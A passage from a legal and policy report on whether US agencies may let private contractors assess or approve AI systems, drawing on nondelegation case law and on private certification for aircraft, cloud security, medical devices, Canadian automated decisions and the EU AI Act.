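The hardest recent cases concern the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private nonprofit corporation that does much more than advise. In 2020 Congress gave it the job of writing and enforcing national rules for thoroughbred racing, overseen by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). At first the FTC had to approve any proposed rule that was consistent with the statute. When commenters objected to the Authority's rules on horseshoes, the FTC told them it had no power to question the Authority's policy views. The Fifth Circuit struck down the arrangement in 2022. Congress then gave the FTC power to repeal, add to and change the rules, and the three appeals courts that have considered the amended rulemaking system have all upheld it.

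The courts disagree about enforcement. The racing Authority can investigate people, subpoena records, search barns, impose fines and sue for injunctions without asking the FTC, which can review a fine only afterward. On June 11, 2026, the Fifth Circuit held these powers unconstitutional for the second time, after the Supreme Court had told it to reconsider in light of *Consumers' Research*. In the court's opinion, *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, Duncan (2026) reasoned that the company in *Consumers' Research* only made recommendations, whereas the Authority acts before the FTC reviews anything. He compared this to a city letting car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers, with the police reviewing the fines later; most people would say that the enthusiasts were enforcing the speed limit.

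The Sixth Circuit upheld the same powers in December 2025, reasoning that the FTC could use its rulemaking power to control how the Authority enforces the law, for example by banning overbroad subpoenas. Duncan replied that an agency can't use a rule to rewrite a division of labor that Congress put in the statute. The two courts disagree about whether it is enough that the FTC could impose supervision, or whether the statute must guarantee it.

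The conflict was still unresolved in late summer 2026. The Fifth Circuit put its ruling on hold, so the racing law stayed in effect throughout the circuit except in Louisiana, according to the law firm FBT Gibbons' *Off to the Races* (2026). The Eighth Circuit, which had sided with the Sixth in 2024, also had to reconsider its decision and had not yet ruled. On May 15, Oklahoma and other challengers asked the Supreme Court to review the Sixth Circuit's decision, according to the docket in *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026). The Authority's response is dated August 28.

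Most AI contractors are easier to control than the racing Authority. Duncan contrasted the FTC with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can take over enforcement from the private body that polices stockbrokers, remove its directors or withdraw its recognition. An agency can usually end a contract and do the work another way, if it has kept the ability to do so. The comparison is more worrying if a contractor both runs an AI system and acts on its output. A company that froze suspicious benefit payments, with officials reviewing only the cases that claimants appealed, would act before officials did, much as the Authority does.

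### Whether the agency's statute allows it

An agency that passes the constitutional test may still lack permission from Congress. The main authority on this question is *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004), decided by the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court that hears many challenges to federal agencies. Before that decision, some precedents seemed to forbid agencies from passing decisions to outsiders, while others seemed to allow it. Stephenson, a law professor who was a clerk at the time, recalls in *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves* (2023) that the law looked like "a confusing mess".

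The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required the FCC to determine which parts of their networks established phone companies had to share with new competitors, considering whether competitors would be "impaired" without access. The FCC provisionally found impairment nationwide for the switches that serve homes and small businesses, and left state regulators to make exceptions. The states could define the relevant markets almost as they liked. Anyone unhappy with a state's decision could ask the FCC for a ruling, but the FCC did not promise to give one.

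The court threw out the arrangement. It held that an agency may normally delegate a decision Congress has given it to its own subordinates, unless Congress intended otherwise. But the agency may not delegate the decision to outsiders, whether private companies or state governments, without affirmative evidence that Congress authorized this. The FCC argued that the Act didn't forbid the arrangement, but the court replied that the lack of a prohibition did not amount to authorization. It added that an agency's general authority to decide does not include authority to let someone outside the federal government decide.

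The court treated insiders and outsiders differently partly because an agency is clearly responsible for its own staff's bad decisions, but less clearly responsible for an outsider's. Outsiders may also pursue goals that differ from the agency's, which the court called the "policy drift inherent in any principal-agent relationship". The Office of Federal Procurement Policy rejected a principal-agent test for contracts as unhelpful in 2011, but the idea already has a place in administrative law.

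The ruling leaves agencies a good deal of room to use outside help. The court described three kinds of involvement in which the agency still makes the decision:

- **Conditions.** An agency may require an applicant to get someone else's approval first, if that approval is reasonably connected to the agency's own decision. For example, the superintendent of a national seashore could require drivers to hold a permit from the neighboring town.
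- **Facts.** An agency may have an outsider collect information. In a 1994 case, a court let an agency hire a contractor to survey residential treatment centers, because the agency kept the final decision on certifying them.
- **Advice.** An agency may ask an outsider to recommend policies, provided that it makes the final decision itself. It may not "rubber-stamp" the outsider's decisions, and a vague claim to have the last word will not rescue an unlawful delegation.

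Of these cases, the treatment center case is the closest to an AI assessment. A contractor inspected the center against the agency's standards and reported back, much as a tester would run an AI system on past claims. But inspecting a treatment center may leave less to the contractor's judgment than deciding what counts as harm from a new AI system. The D.C. Circuit rejected the FCC's claim that the states were only finding facts, because they were making crucial decisions about how to define markets and apply a general standard. A contractor makes similar decisions when it chooses which claimants to compare and how large a difference between them is a problem.

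### A draft and a final finding

The table applies the three limits to a contractor that assesses the benefits system.

| Limit | The contractor drafts the assessment, and an official can reject it | The contractor's finding is final |
|---|---|---|
| Constitution | Very likely lawful | Doubtful if the finding controls how the government treats people |
| The agency's statute | Lawful as advice or fact-gathering | Unlawful without authorization from Congress, if the finding settles something Congress left to the agency |
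| Procurement policy | Allowed with safeguards, unless the contractor preempts the official's decision | Forbidden |

The condition in the statutory row could defeat many lawsuits. The Telecommunications Act required "the Commission" to determine impairment, but no statute appears to specify who must accept the risks of an agency's AI. That duty comes only from M-25-21. A claimant would therefore need to connect the contractor's finding to a power that Congress did assign, such as deciding who qualifies for benefits. The claimant could argue that whoever chose the threshold decided part of the claim. The agency would answer that the threshold only determined which claims a caseworker checked. The claimant would have a stronger case if the system denied claims outright.

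An agency might also write a contract under which the contractor's finding takes effect unless an official objects within five days. This falls between a draft and a final finding. The official's chance to refuse may satisfy the Constitution after *Consumers' Research*. The arrangement looks weaker under *U.S. Telecom*, where the FCC's oversight was "neither timely nor assured", and weaker still if the official has no staff who could read the finding in five days.

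An agency has more freedom to let a contractor reject an AI system than approve one. It could refuse to consider any system that fails an outside laboratory's test and still decide for itself whether to use those that pass. A failing grade would be final, but requiring a pass would be a reasonable condition that the agency chose, like the seashore permit.

### Why the procurement limit is hard to enforce

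Procurement policy is the strictest of the three limits on contractors and the hardest to enforce in court. OMB's Policy Letter 11-01 says that it creates no enforceable right and should not be used as a basis for challenging an agency that departs from it. M-25-21, which carries out a January 2025 executive order with a similar disclaimer, gives people outside the government no way to enforce its minimum practices. OMB or an agency's own leaders can correct the agency, but a claimant can't sue on the ground that the independent review never took place.

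Disclaimers like these are routine. If every departure from internal guidance could lead to a lawsuit, OMB would probably write less guidance and make it vaguer. But with the disclaimers, enforcement depends on officials who may have approved the contract themselves.

The FAR, unlike the letter, has the force of law, but a challenger still needs the right to invoke it in court. Federal employees, who have an interest in keeping work in-house, have mostly failed to establish that right. In *National Federation of Federal Employees v. Cheney* (1989), the D.C. Circuit ruled that employees and their union could not challenge a military decision to contract out their jobs, because Congress had not intended the relevant laws to protect them.

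The FAIR Act lets unions and companies challenge an agency's annual list of activities that are not inherently governmental, and then appeal the decision within the agency. However, the list covers only work that federal employees perform. If an agency has always used contractors to assess its AI, that work isn't on the list, so a union would have nothing to challenge.

### Bid protests

A company that objects to the terms or award of a federal contract can file a protest with the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, or sue in the Court of Federal Claims. Either body can consider whether the contract would assign inherently governmental work to a contractor. GAO did so in *Brian X. Scott* (2006), in which the protester argued that Army solicitations for armed security in Iraq would have private guards doing work reserved to the government. GAO denied the protest,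 in part because Defense Department policy allowed contractors to provide such security.

That decision predates Policy Letter 11-01, in which OMB reserved some combat-related security work for federal employees, but it still shows why a similar protest over AI would be difficult. The FAR's list does not mention judging AI systems. The protester would also have to show that the agency's written determination was unreasonable, usually by relying on a statement of work that describes the contractor's role as support.

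Few companies have any reason to try. Only an actual or prospective bidder with a direct economic interest may protest, and a bidder that proved the work was inherently governmental would lose its own chance to be hired for it. In August 2025 the full Federal Circuit, which hears appeals from the Court of Federal Claims, confirmed this limit on who may protest. Percipient.ai, a company that sells computer vision software, complained that an intelligence agency had failed to consider commercial products like its own. The court held that Percipient.ai could not sue because it had not bid on the main contract and could not have performed it.

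Timing is another obstacle. A company that objects to a solicitation's terms generally has to protest before bids are due, and GAO does not ordinarily review how an agency manages a contract after the award. The contract under which Ortiz received his assessment may have been proper when the agency signed it, and by the time anyone noticed a problem, it was too late to protest.

### Inspectors general and Congress

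An agency's inspector general, its internal watchdog, can investigate what happens after a contract is awarded. Inspectors general can read the agency's files, interview its employees and subpoena a contractor's documents, so they could find out whether Ortiz saw anything besides totals. They don't need to show that anyone suffered an injury. But they can only recommend changes, and their audits often come out long after a system is in use.

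The independence of inspectors general is also less secure than it was. President Trump removed about 17 of them in January 2025. That September, a federal judge ruled that the removals were unlawful because the president had not given Congress the required notice and reasons, but the judge did not reinstate them.

Congress has the most power to enforce the limits, but it is also the least predictable in using that power. It can hold hearings, ask GAO for an audit, withhold money from a program or change the law. Since 2010 it has required civilian agencies to compile inventories of their service contracts and check whether contractors are performing inherently governmental functions. An agency could use that review to examine its AI assessments, although the inventories record what it bought and how much it paid, with little information about who made a judgment. The simplest change would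 be a statute saying that a federal official must accept the risks of high-impact AI. A person harmed by a contractor's final finding could then argue, as the phone companies did, that the agency had given away a decision Congress had assigned to it.

### Suits by people harmed

People who lose a job or benefits because of a vendor's system have had more success arguing instead that the government cannot take something important from them for reasons it can't explain. They have not needed to show that the contract was improper.

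In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers challenged scores that the software company SAS calculated from their students' test results. The district had used low scores as grounds for ending teachers' contracts. SAS treated its methods as trade secrets, so teachers could not check their scores, and the district did not check them either. The district also could not correct a single score quickly, because changing one teacher's data could alter other teachers' scores.

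The court let the teachers' due process claim go to trial. It accepted that SAS could keep its trade secrets, but not that the district could dismiss teachers based on scores nobody could verify. The judge wrote that if the policy denied teachers due process, the remedy was to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact". The parties settled, and the district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers while they remained unverifiable. The case therefore produced no final judgment, and a trial court's opinion does not bind other courts.

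In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal court went further, finding in 2016 that an Idaho formula was so unreliable that using it violated due process. The state used the formula to set Medicaid budgets for adults with developmental disabilities, and some of them sued when their budgets fell. Idaho had built the formula on a small and flawed set of records and had not kept testing it. The people affected also got too little explanation to contest their budgets effectively. The court ordered the state to fix the formula and give people a fairer way to appeal.

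Both cases involved state or local governments, but the Fifth Amendment imposes a similar duty on federal agencies. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh what a person stands to lose, the risk of error and how much further safeguards would reduce it, and the burden those safeguards would place on the government. A veteran whose disability payments stop would have a much stronger claim than someone whose first payment comes a day late. If caseworkers quickly clear the benefits system's wrongful delays, many of the people affected might have no constitutional claim.

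The Administrative Procedure Act also requires federal agencies to explain their decisions, and it lets courts set aside final decisions that are arbitrary. In 2007 the D.C. Circuit struck down parts of a rule on truck drivers' working hours because the agency had not adequately disclosed or explained its model of crash risk. A court would probably not review a signed AI impact assessment by itself, since signing it does not determine anyone's rights. But if an agency denied a claim because of the AI system, the assessment might become part of its defense, which would be weak if the agency could only repeat the vendor's summary.

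These rules encourage an agency to get access to a vendor's methods and results, which helps an official make a real decision, but they do not require the official to make one. An agency could get its explanation from the contractor after someone sues, although courts are supposed to judge a decision by the reasons the agency gave when it made the decision.

A claimant will rarely get to ask Ortiz what he understood. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), a case about livestock market fees, the Supreme Court ruled that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the responsible official must actually consider the evidence, though subordinates may sift and analyze it. When the same dispute returned in 1941, the Court said that the challengers should not have been allowed to question the Secretary of Agriculture about how he decided. Courts now presume that officials did their duty, and if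 there is a written explanation, they normally require strong evidence of bad faith before letting anyone question the official. The claimant would therefore have to rely on the documents. Lee's file, with its questions and its breakdown by language, would help her agency defend the decision. If Ortiz's file held only the contractor's report, his agency would have to argue that a court should presume he had read it.

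Suing the contractor is no easier. The Supreme Court held in *Correctional Services Corp. v. Malesko* (2001) that people cannot sue a private company working for the federal government for damages over constitutional violations. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence, generally does not cover independent contractors' negligence. A claimant might still sue the company under state law, but she would have to prove that the company owed her a duty of care and that its assessment, rather than the official's decision to rely on it, caused the harm.

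## Safety findings that governments already let private bodies make

A court will usually accept a private company's role in government if Congress authorized it and an agency supervises it. Congress has authorized such a role in aircraft safety, where Boeing's own employees can certify that an airliner is fit to fly. Few safety judgments put more lives at stake, so this example counts against the view that such judgments inherently belong to officials.

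The table sets out that arrangement and four others.

| Arrangement | Who gathers the evidence | Who makes the finding | Who pays the assessor | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (US) | The manufacturer's employees | The same employees for delegated matters, otherwise the government | The manufacturer | Statute |
| Cloud security (US) | A private assessor | A federal program certifies the service, and an agency official accepts the risk of using it | The cloud provider | Statute |
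| Medical devices (US) | An accredited private reviewer | The government | The manufacturer | Statute |
| Automated decisions (Canada) | The department, then expert reviewers | A senior official | The department | Government policy |
| High-risk AI (EU) | The AI's provider, sometimes with a private certifier | The provider or certifier judges the system, and a public body that uses it assesses the effect on rights | The provider | EU regulation |

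Private bodies make the finding themselves only for aircraft and for AI systems sold in the EU. In the other three cases they supply evidence or advice, and a government office decides.

### Aircraft certification

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate to approve an airliner's design, and then an airworthiness certificate to confirm that an individual airplane is safe to operate. Under the FAA's Organization Designation Authorization program, a manufacturer sets up and pays a unit of its own employees to do much of this work on the agency's behalf.

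Under *U.S. Telecom*, the 2004 phone case, an agency could not hand over such decisions without permission from Congress. The aviation statute permits the FAA to delegate to a qualified private person both the inspections needed for a certificate and the power to issue it. The FAA may withdraw a delegation at any time, and anyone affected by a delegate's action may ask the agency to reconsider it.

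The FAA has also decided much of what counts as safe in advance. Its standards for large airliners require any catastrophic failure to be "extremely improbable", which its guidance defines as about one in a billion flight hours. Checking a design against that limit takes great skill, but the person who does it doesn't decide how many crashes are acceptable. An agency divides the work in the same way if it first sets a limit on wrongful delays of benefit claims, then has a contractor check whether an AI system meets it.

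The Boeing 737 MAX showed how a private finding can go wrong even under a numerical limit. The airplane's new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS used only one of the two sensors that measure the airplane's angle to the oncoming air, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*. False readings set it off more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both airplanes crashed, killing 346 people.

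The severity of an MCAS failure depended on how quickly pilots reacted, and federal guidelines assumed they would take about four seconds. The House committee's majority staff found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator, and that Boeing kept the result from the FAA, though no rule required the company to share it. In 2016 a Boeing employee who represented the FAA raised concerns inside the company but did not relay them to the agency, according to the trade magazine Business Jet Traveler. The committee staff found "inherent conflicts of interest" in the arrangement.

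The Transportation Department Inspector General's 2021 audit, *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that limitations in the FAA's guidance still led to a significant misunderstanding of MCAS. The same office had reported in 2020 that Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development. The FAA's flight test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers did not. The more important lesson for AI is that an agency can complete every required step while the people responsible misunderstand the system.

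Delegation may not be entirely to blame. The four-second assumption came from federal guidelines, so a government engineer might have used it too. But a government engineer who learned of the ten-second result would have had less reason to keep quiet about it, because they wouldn't have worked for a company that sells airplanes.

Congress responded with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which kept delegation but narrowed it. The FAA must now review and validate the assumptions about human behavior before it delegates the finding that a feature on a large airliner complies, if the feature's failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. Routine matters are exempt. The Act also requires the FAA to approve each employee who will represent the agency, prohibits managers from interfering with those employees, and requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical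 information.

The rule on human behavior would suit AI well. Impact assessments often rely on a caseworker or doctor noticing when the system is wrong, but even the experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment often didn't. An agency could let a contractor measure the system's errors but do its own tests of how often its staff catch them.

The other reforms have had mixed results. In the 2021 audit, the DOT Office of Inspector General wrote that it was unclear whether the FAA's oversight could identify future high-risk problems at Boeing's unit. The FAA accepted all 14 of the audit's recommendations. In 2024, an expert panel created by the Act found that Boeing's reorganization of the unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against unit members, but that some remained, particularly over pay and furloughs.

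The FAA has since returned some of the work to Boeing. It had stopped letting the company issue airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's overall authorization for three years, and that September it let the company issue some certificates again, in alternate weeks with the agency, according to the FAA (2025). Over the next eight months, the agency found that production quality was comparable whether it or Boeing issued the certificates. The FAA (2026) says Boeing resumed issuing them for all 737 MAX and 787 airplanes on July 20, 2026.

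Agencies rarely get such a direct comparison between a private assessor and an official, and it would be worth copying for AI. But the FAA announced the result without figures, and Boeing knew about the comparison while it was going on. The comparison also covered the easier kind of finding, whether a finished airplane is sound and matches an approved design. The MAX process had failed on the harder kind, whether the design itself was safe.

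An airplane can still be defective when the government itself issues the certificate. In January 2024, when only the FAA was issuing certificates for the 737 MAX, a panel blew off a nearly new one over Oregon because bolts were missing. The agency has since extended delegation to new work. A revised order from late 2025 lets authorized companies do some certification of airmen, according to the business aviation association NBAA (2025).

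### Cloud security and the official who signs

GSA runs the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) so that agencies don't each have to repeat the security review of the same cloud service. The provider hires a private assessor to test the service. FedRAMP reviews the results and decides whether to certify the service, and an official at each agency decides whether that agency should use it. Under a 2022 law, agencies presume that the assessment behind a FedRAMP approval is adequate, but they remain responsible for their own security.

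The agency official's decision is the closest existing parallel to accepting the risk of an AI use. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes the government's computer-security guidelines, calls this person the authorizing official. NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (Special Publication 800-37) describes the role in federal agencies as "an inherent U.S. Government function" that only government personnel may hold. The official may appoint a representative to do nearly everything else, but not to make the decision or sign the document that accepts the risk. The assessor, by contrast, can be any individual, group or organization. NIST's catalog of security controls, as reproduced in CSF Tools' *CA-6*, likewise states that "authorizing officials must be federal employees".

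OMB requires agencies to use NIST's framework, and OMB's circular on managing information also defines the authorizing official as a senior federal official. The government has therefore long treated accepting a system's security risk as something no contractor may do. NIST does not use the procurement tests to justify this rule, and a security guideline can't determine what the FAIR Act means. But accepting the risk of wrongly withholding someone's benefits seems no less a job for officials than accepting the risk of a data breach.

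NIST's policy is also more specific than OMB's AI policy, M-25-21. NIST requires the authorizing official to decide explicitly how independent the assessor must be and to keep reviewing whether the risk is still acceptable. The official can withdraw the authorization if it isn't. M-25-21 assigns neither job to a named official. A weakness of both policies is that the executive whose program needs the system may also be the person who accepts its risk.

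Requiring officials to sign an approval hasn't always given them a real choice. The news organization ProPublica reconstructed FedRAMP's review of GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government data. The Justice Department approved the service for its own use in early 2020, and other agencies adopted it while FedRAMP was still asking for diagrams of how it encrypted data. A former FedRAMP reviewer said two assessment firms working for Microsoft had privately admitted that it was "difficult to impossible" to get enough information from the company. One of the firms, Kratos, denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet, and Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation.

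FedRAMP ended the review in 2023 after 480 hours of work, then restarted it the next year with a new team. That team finished reviewing only two of the many services in the package and reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture". FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway in December 2024, with conditions and a warning about unknown risks, largely because refusing would have disrupted the agencies already using it. These reviewers had the expertise Ortiz lacked when he approved the benefits system, but like him they had no practical alternative to approval.

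The private admissions came through a channel that FedRAMP had encouraged so that assessors could pass on criticism they were unwilling to share with their clients. The channel revealed problems the government might otherwise have missed. But if assessors will speak freely only in private, their official reports can't be worth much. GSA says that assessors should record such problems as formal findings, and that the payment arrangement creates no inherent conflict of interest for professional auditors.

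FedRAMP now has about two dozen employees. GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP only makes sure agencies have the information to decide whether a service is secure enough, and doesn't judge that itself. This arrangement is reasonable only if agencies are able to decide, and ProPublica found that they often lack the staff and resources for a thorough review.

FedRAMP's recent changes make the division more explicit. In January 2026, it proposed labels to separate its approvals from agencies' own and asked for comment on requiring providers to report their assessment costs (FedRAMP 2026). In June it issued its Consolidated Rules and widely released FedRAMP 20x, a new approval path that relies on more measurable evidence (FedRAMP, *Propelling Change*, 2026). FedRAMP now calls its approval a "certification" to avoid confusion with an agency's authorization, according to the law firm Davis Wright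 Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026).

When FedRAMP itself completes the official assessment, assessors no longer recommend for or against certification, according to FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation*. They check whether the provider did what it documented and whether the measures work, then report their findings. On the older path, where an agency sponsors the service, officials still mostly rely on the assessor's full recommendation.

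An agency could use the same rule for AI. The contractor would report error rates and gaps in the evidence without recommending deployment, and the official would decide whether to deploy the system. A busy official might still treat a list of minor findings as a recommendation to deploy. Under the new rules, the provider keeps the assessor's summaries in its own records, and FedRAMP relies on the assessor to verify that the provider did not change their meaning. An agency that hires an AI assessor should instead have the report sent straight to the official.

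### Medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets outside organizations do the first review of some low- and moderate-risk medical devices but makes every final decision itself. The manufacturer usually has to file an application, called a 510(k), showing that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. A 1997 law lets the manufacturer pay an accredited reviewer to examine the application. The reviewer can't be owned by a device maker or have financial ties to one. It has the manufacturer fix any problems, then sends the FDA a recommendation.

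The FDA's *Third Party Review Organization Performance Report* (2026) covers October 2022 through March 2026. In that time the FDA closed 233 of these applications, all of which the outside reviewers had recommended for clearance. The FDA cleared 203 devices and refused 9. The other 21 applications ended without a ruling, mostly because the manufacturer withdrew.

A record of 233 favorable recommendations is weak evidence of bias, because reviewers work with manufacturers until a file is ready, and hopeless applications may never reach the FDA. The FDA's own conduct is more informative. It asked for more information 64 times and disagreed with the reviewer in about 4 percent of the cases it decided, so its approval is not automatic. However, these figures measure agreement, not whether the cleared devices turned out to be safe.

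Few manufacturers use the program. The FDA accepted 77 applications from outside reviewers in fiscal year 2023 and 67 in 2025, out of the thousands of 510(k)s it handles each year. Two of the nine accredited organizations handled 226 of the 233 closed applications. An agency that expects a competitive market in AI assessors could end up relying on one or two firms.

The FDA once hoped to save its staff more work. Citeline's *Third-Party Review* described a plan under which, within three years, almost no applications from certified reviewers would need substantial re-review by FDA staff. The FDA still took about 30 to 40 days on average to decide these applications in each of the last three full fiscal years. It has to keep people who could do the reviews themselves in order to know when a reviewer is wrong, and that need limits how much any agency can save by delegating.

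### Canada's peer reviewers

In Canada, a federal department that automates administrative decisions must follow the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. The department fills in a questionnaire called an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the score puts the system at one of four levels. Qualified experts must review any system at level 2 or above. The department must publish their review, or a plain-language summary, before the system goes into production.

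The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* lists contracted vendors as possible reviewers, alongside government experts, academics and researchers from civil society groups. Reviewers must disclose conflicts of interest, which can include being paid for the review or having any involvement in designing the system. If the department can't mitigate a conflict, it should end the agreement, so hiring the company that built the system to review it would be hard to justify. At level 4 the department needs at least two experts and two independent reports.

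The reviewers only advise. The department responds in writing, either committing to changes or explaining why it rejects a recommendation. The review and the response both go to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the program before launch. Under the directive, only the head of the department can approve level 3 systems, and only the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, can approve level 4 systems.

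The Canadian guide advises departments to choose outside experts as reviewers, while in the United States M-25-21 requires a reviewer within the agency. An outsider has less to fear from the manager who wants the system running, while an insider is accountable as an official. An American agency is free to use both. The larger difference may be that Canada publishes the review, which lets people who know the program find mistakes in it. No one appears to have counted how often a Canadian review changed or stopped a system, so there is little evidence of how well the process works.

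### The EU's two assessments

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a company that provides a high-risk AI system must use a procedure called a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. For most kinds of high-risk use, a public body that uses the system must separately assess its effect on fundamental rights.

Private certifiers, which the Act calls notified bodies, play a small part in this. For most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including hiring and public benefits, the provider assesses its own system. It needs a notified body mainly for biometric systems, and then only if official technical standards don't exist or it hasn't fully applied them. The provider chooses and pays the notified body. But if the police or the immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public authority replaces the private certifier. European lawmakers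 were thus unwilling to let a private certifier make even the technical finding in some of the most sensitive cases.

The rights assessment covers how the public body will use the system, whom it could harm and how, how people will oversee it, and what happens if something goes wrong. The public body must report the results to a supervisory authority. But in similar cases it may reuse an earlier assessment, including one by the provider, and the Act doesn't prohibit it from hiring a consultant to write a new one. M-25-21 likewise assigns responsibility for the AI impact assessment without ensuring that anyone at the agency has thought it through.

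Neither assessment is mandatory yet. An amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 moved the starting date for Annex III systems from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. The rights assessment is part of the same set of rules, so its starting date moved too. AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, has until August 2, 2028. The European Commission had proposed a delay partly because the technical standards weren't ready.

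### Which conditions AI assessment meets

These arrangements differ on four conditions that affect how safely a government can rely on a private assessor.

| Arrangement | Settled standard | Statutory authority | Assessor's independence | Expertise the government keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a finished airplane | Yes, the approved design | Yes | Low | High |
| Judging a new aircraft design | Partly | Yes, narrower since 2020 | Low | Too low for MCAS |
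| Cloud security | Yes, detailed controls | Yes | Moderate | Low at FedRAMP, varies by agency |
| Medical devices | Partly, by comparison with an older device | Yes | Moderate | High |
| Canadian automated decisions | Few limits | No, policy only | Moderate to high | Varies by department |
| High-risk AI in the EU | Still in preparation | Yes | Low where providers assess themselves | Too early to judge |
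| US federal AI | Required steps, few limits | None specific to AI | Mixed | Uneven |

Who pays the assessor seems to matter less than one might expect. In all three American programs the company under review pays, yet the FDA regularly questions what its reviewers send, while FedRAMP felt unable to refuse GCC High. The FDA has staff who can evaluate the reviewers' files, and it decides before the device goes on sale. The FAA could take back the job of issuing certificates from Boeing in 2019 because it had inspectors to do it. These cases suggest a fifth condition, that the government must be able to refuse approval or take back the work without disrupting everything that depends on it. Three programs are too few to prove this, and their outcomes are hard to compare.

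Federal AI assessment is weakest on statutory authority and settled standards. No statute appears to let a contractor make a final finding about an agency's AI. M-25-21 requires tests but mostly doesn't say what result is good enough. NIST has a voluntary framework for AI risk, and companies can be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI. Neither sets a pass mark for a system that screens benefit claims or predicts suicide. No federal program appears to accredit AI assessors the way FedRAMP and the FDA accredit theirs.

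It could do better on independence, because the agency usually pays the contractor and so can choose one with nothing to sell and see the raw results. But an agency that has announced a launch date may want a favorable report as much as any vendor does. M-25-21 also lets the vendor test its own product, which is less independent than FedRAMP's arrangement. Only some agencies have people with the expertise to challenge an assessor. ProPublica has warned that cuts at FedRAMP matter more as agencies adopt AI tools that draw on sensitive information.

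For now, judging an AI system is more like judging a new aircraft design than checking a finished airplane. An agency could still pick out narrow questions that are more like checking the finished airplane. For example, a competent laboratory could determine today whether a face recognition system meets an error limit that officials have set, using test images the vendor has never seen. Congress could even make the laboratory's answer final.

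### Whether rights findings fit the pattern

The government has turned at least one right into a technical standard. Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act requires federal agencies' technology to be accessible to people with disabilities, and the government has adopted detailed accessibility criteria after public comment. A private tester can check, for example, whether screen-reading software can identify every button on a web page, because officials have already decided what equal access requires.

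Most findings about rights depend more on the circumstances in which a system is used. An accredited laboratory could have certified the size of the gap that Lee's analyst found between Spanish-language claims and the rest. But Lee accepted that gap only because her caseworkers could clear held claims quickly. At an agency that takes ten days to clear a claim, the same certified system might be unacceptable and perhaps unlawful. A laboratory that certifies a product for every buyer can't know how quickly each agency will clear held claims.

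Safety also depends on circumstances. An airliner is safe only with trained pilots and proper maintenance, and the FAA can rely on a certificate for the airplane partly because it also regulates the pilots, mechanics and airlines. Only the agency itself regulates the caseworkers and clinicians around its AI in that way. A private body could certify that the VA's suicide model is accurate, but the certificate wouldn't show whether the VA has enough staff to call the veterans the model flags.

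The more useful distinction is therefore between findings about a product and findings about a particular use of it. Governments have let private bodies make many findings about products. None of the five arrangements lets a private assessor decide for a public body that its use of a system is acceptable, whether the danger is to people's safety or their rights.

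## Whether reliance on contractors erodes an agency's ability to judge

The FDA can rely on outside reviewers of medical devices because it still employs people who could do the reviews themselves. Critics of outsourcing doubt that many agencies can keep that expertise. They argue that an agency that hires out its expert work gradually loses the ability to judge that work, until its officials no longer know when to use their authority to refuse an AI system.

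### How erosion would happen

The argument describes a chain of events, and each step should leave evidence:

1. An agency gives technical work to contractors. Its records should show contracts replacing staff.
2. Employees who used to do the work lose practice, or leave for jobs where they can still do it. Experience should fall after the contracts begin, not before.
3. The agency can no longer specify what it needs or check what it gets. Its contracts should need more changes after signing, and its staff should miss more errors.
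4. The agency hires another contractor to oversee the first.

Overseeing contractors also takes expertise, so hiring it out could further erode an agency's ability to judge. Graduates may also be harder to recruit if they think the public service outsources its most interesting policy work, according to an Australian research summary, *Building up NSW public service capability and driving down use of consultants* (2024).

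Policy Letter 11-01 requires agencies to keep "sufficient internal capability" for critical functions to prevent the loss of control. In November 2010, while still working on the letter, OFPP told agencies to look closely at their contracts for professional and technical services. It cited reports by GAO, inspectors general and others that suggested a growing risk of losing control. But OFPP thought an agency could often fix overreliance by keeping the contractors and spending more on contract management. That remedy works only if people can learn to check expert work without doing any of it, which the critics deny.

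A good test would track agencies before and after they outsourced a function and compare them with similar agencies that kept it in-house. Nobody appears to have done this for AI assessment, and each available study covers only part of how outsourcing might erode an agency's ability to judge.

### GAO's study of AI purchases

The most detailed recent evidence on AI comes from GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (April 2026). GAO studied 13 acquisitions at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs and at GSA. It read 44 contracts and agreements from September 2018 to February 2025 and interviewed the officials involved, as well as officials at the Commerce Department, which includes NIST. GAO picked the 13 acquisitions for variety, so the results don't generalize to other purchases.

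Officials at all five agencies reported limited access to experts such as data scientists and software engineers. Their agreement is less striking than it sounds, because GAO first selected the problems that most of the agencies had raised and then confirmed them with all five, and because few officials would say that they have enough data scientists.

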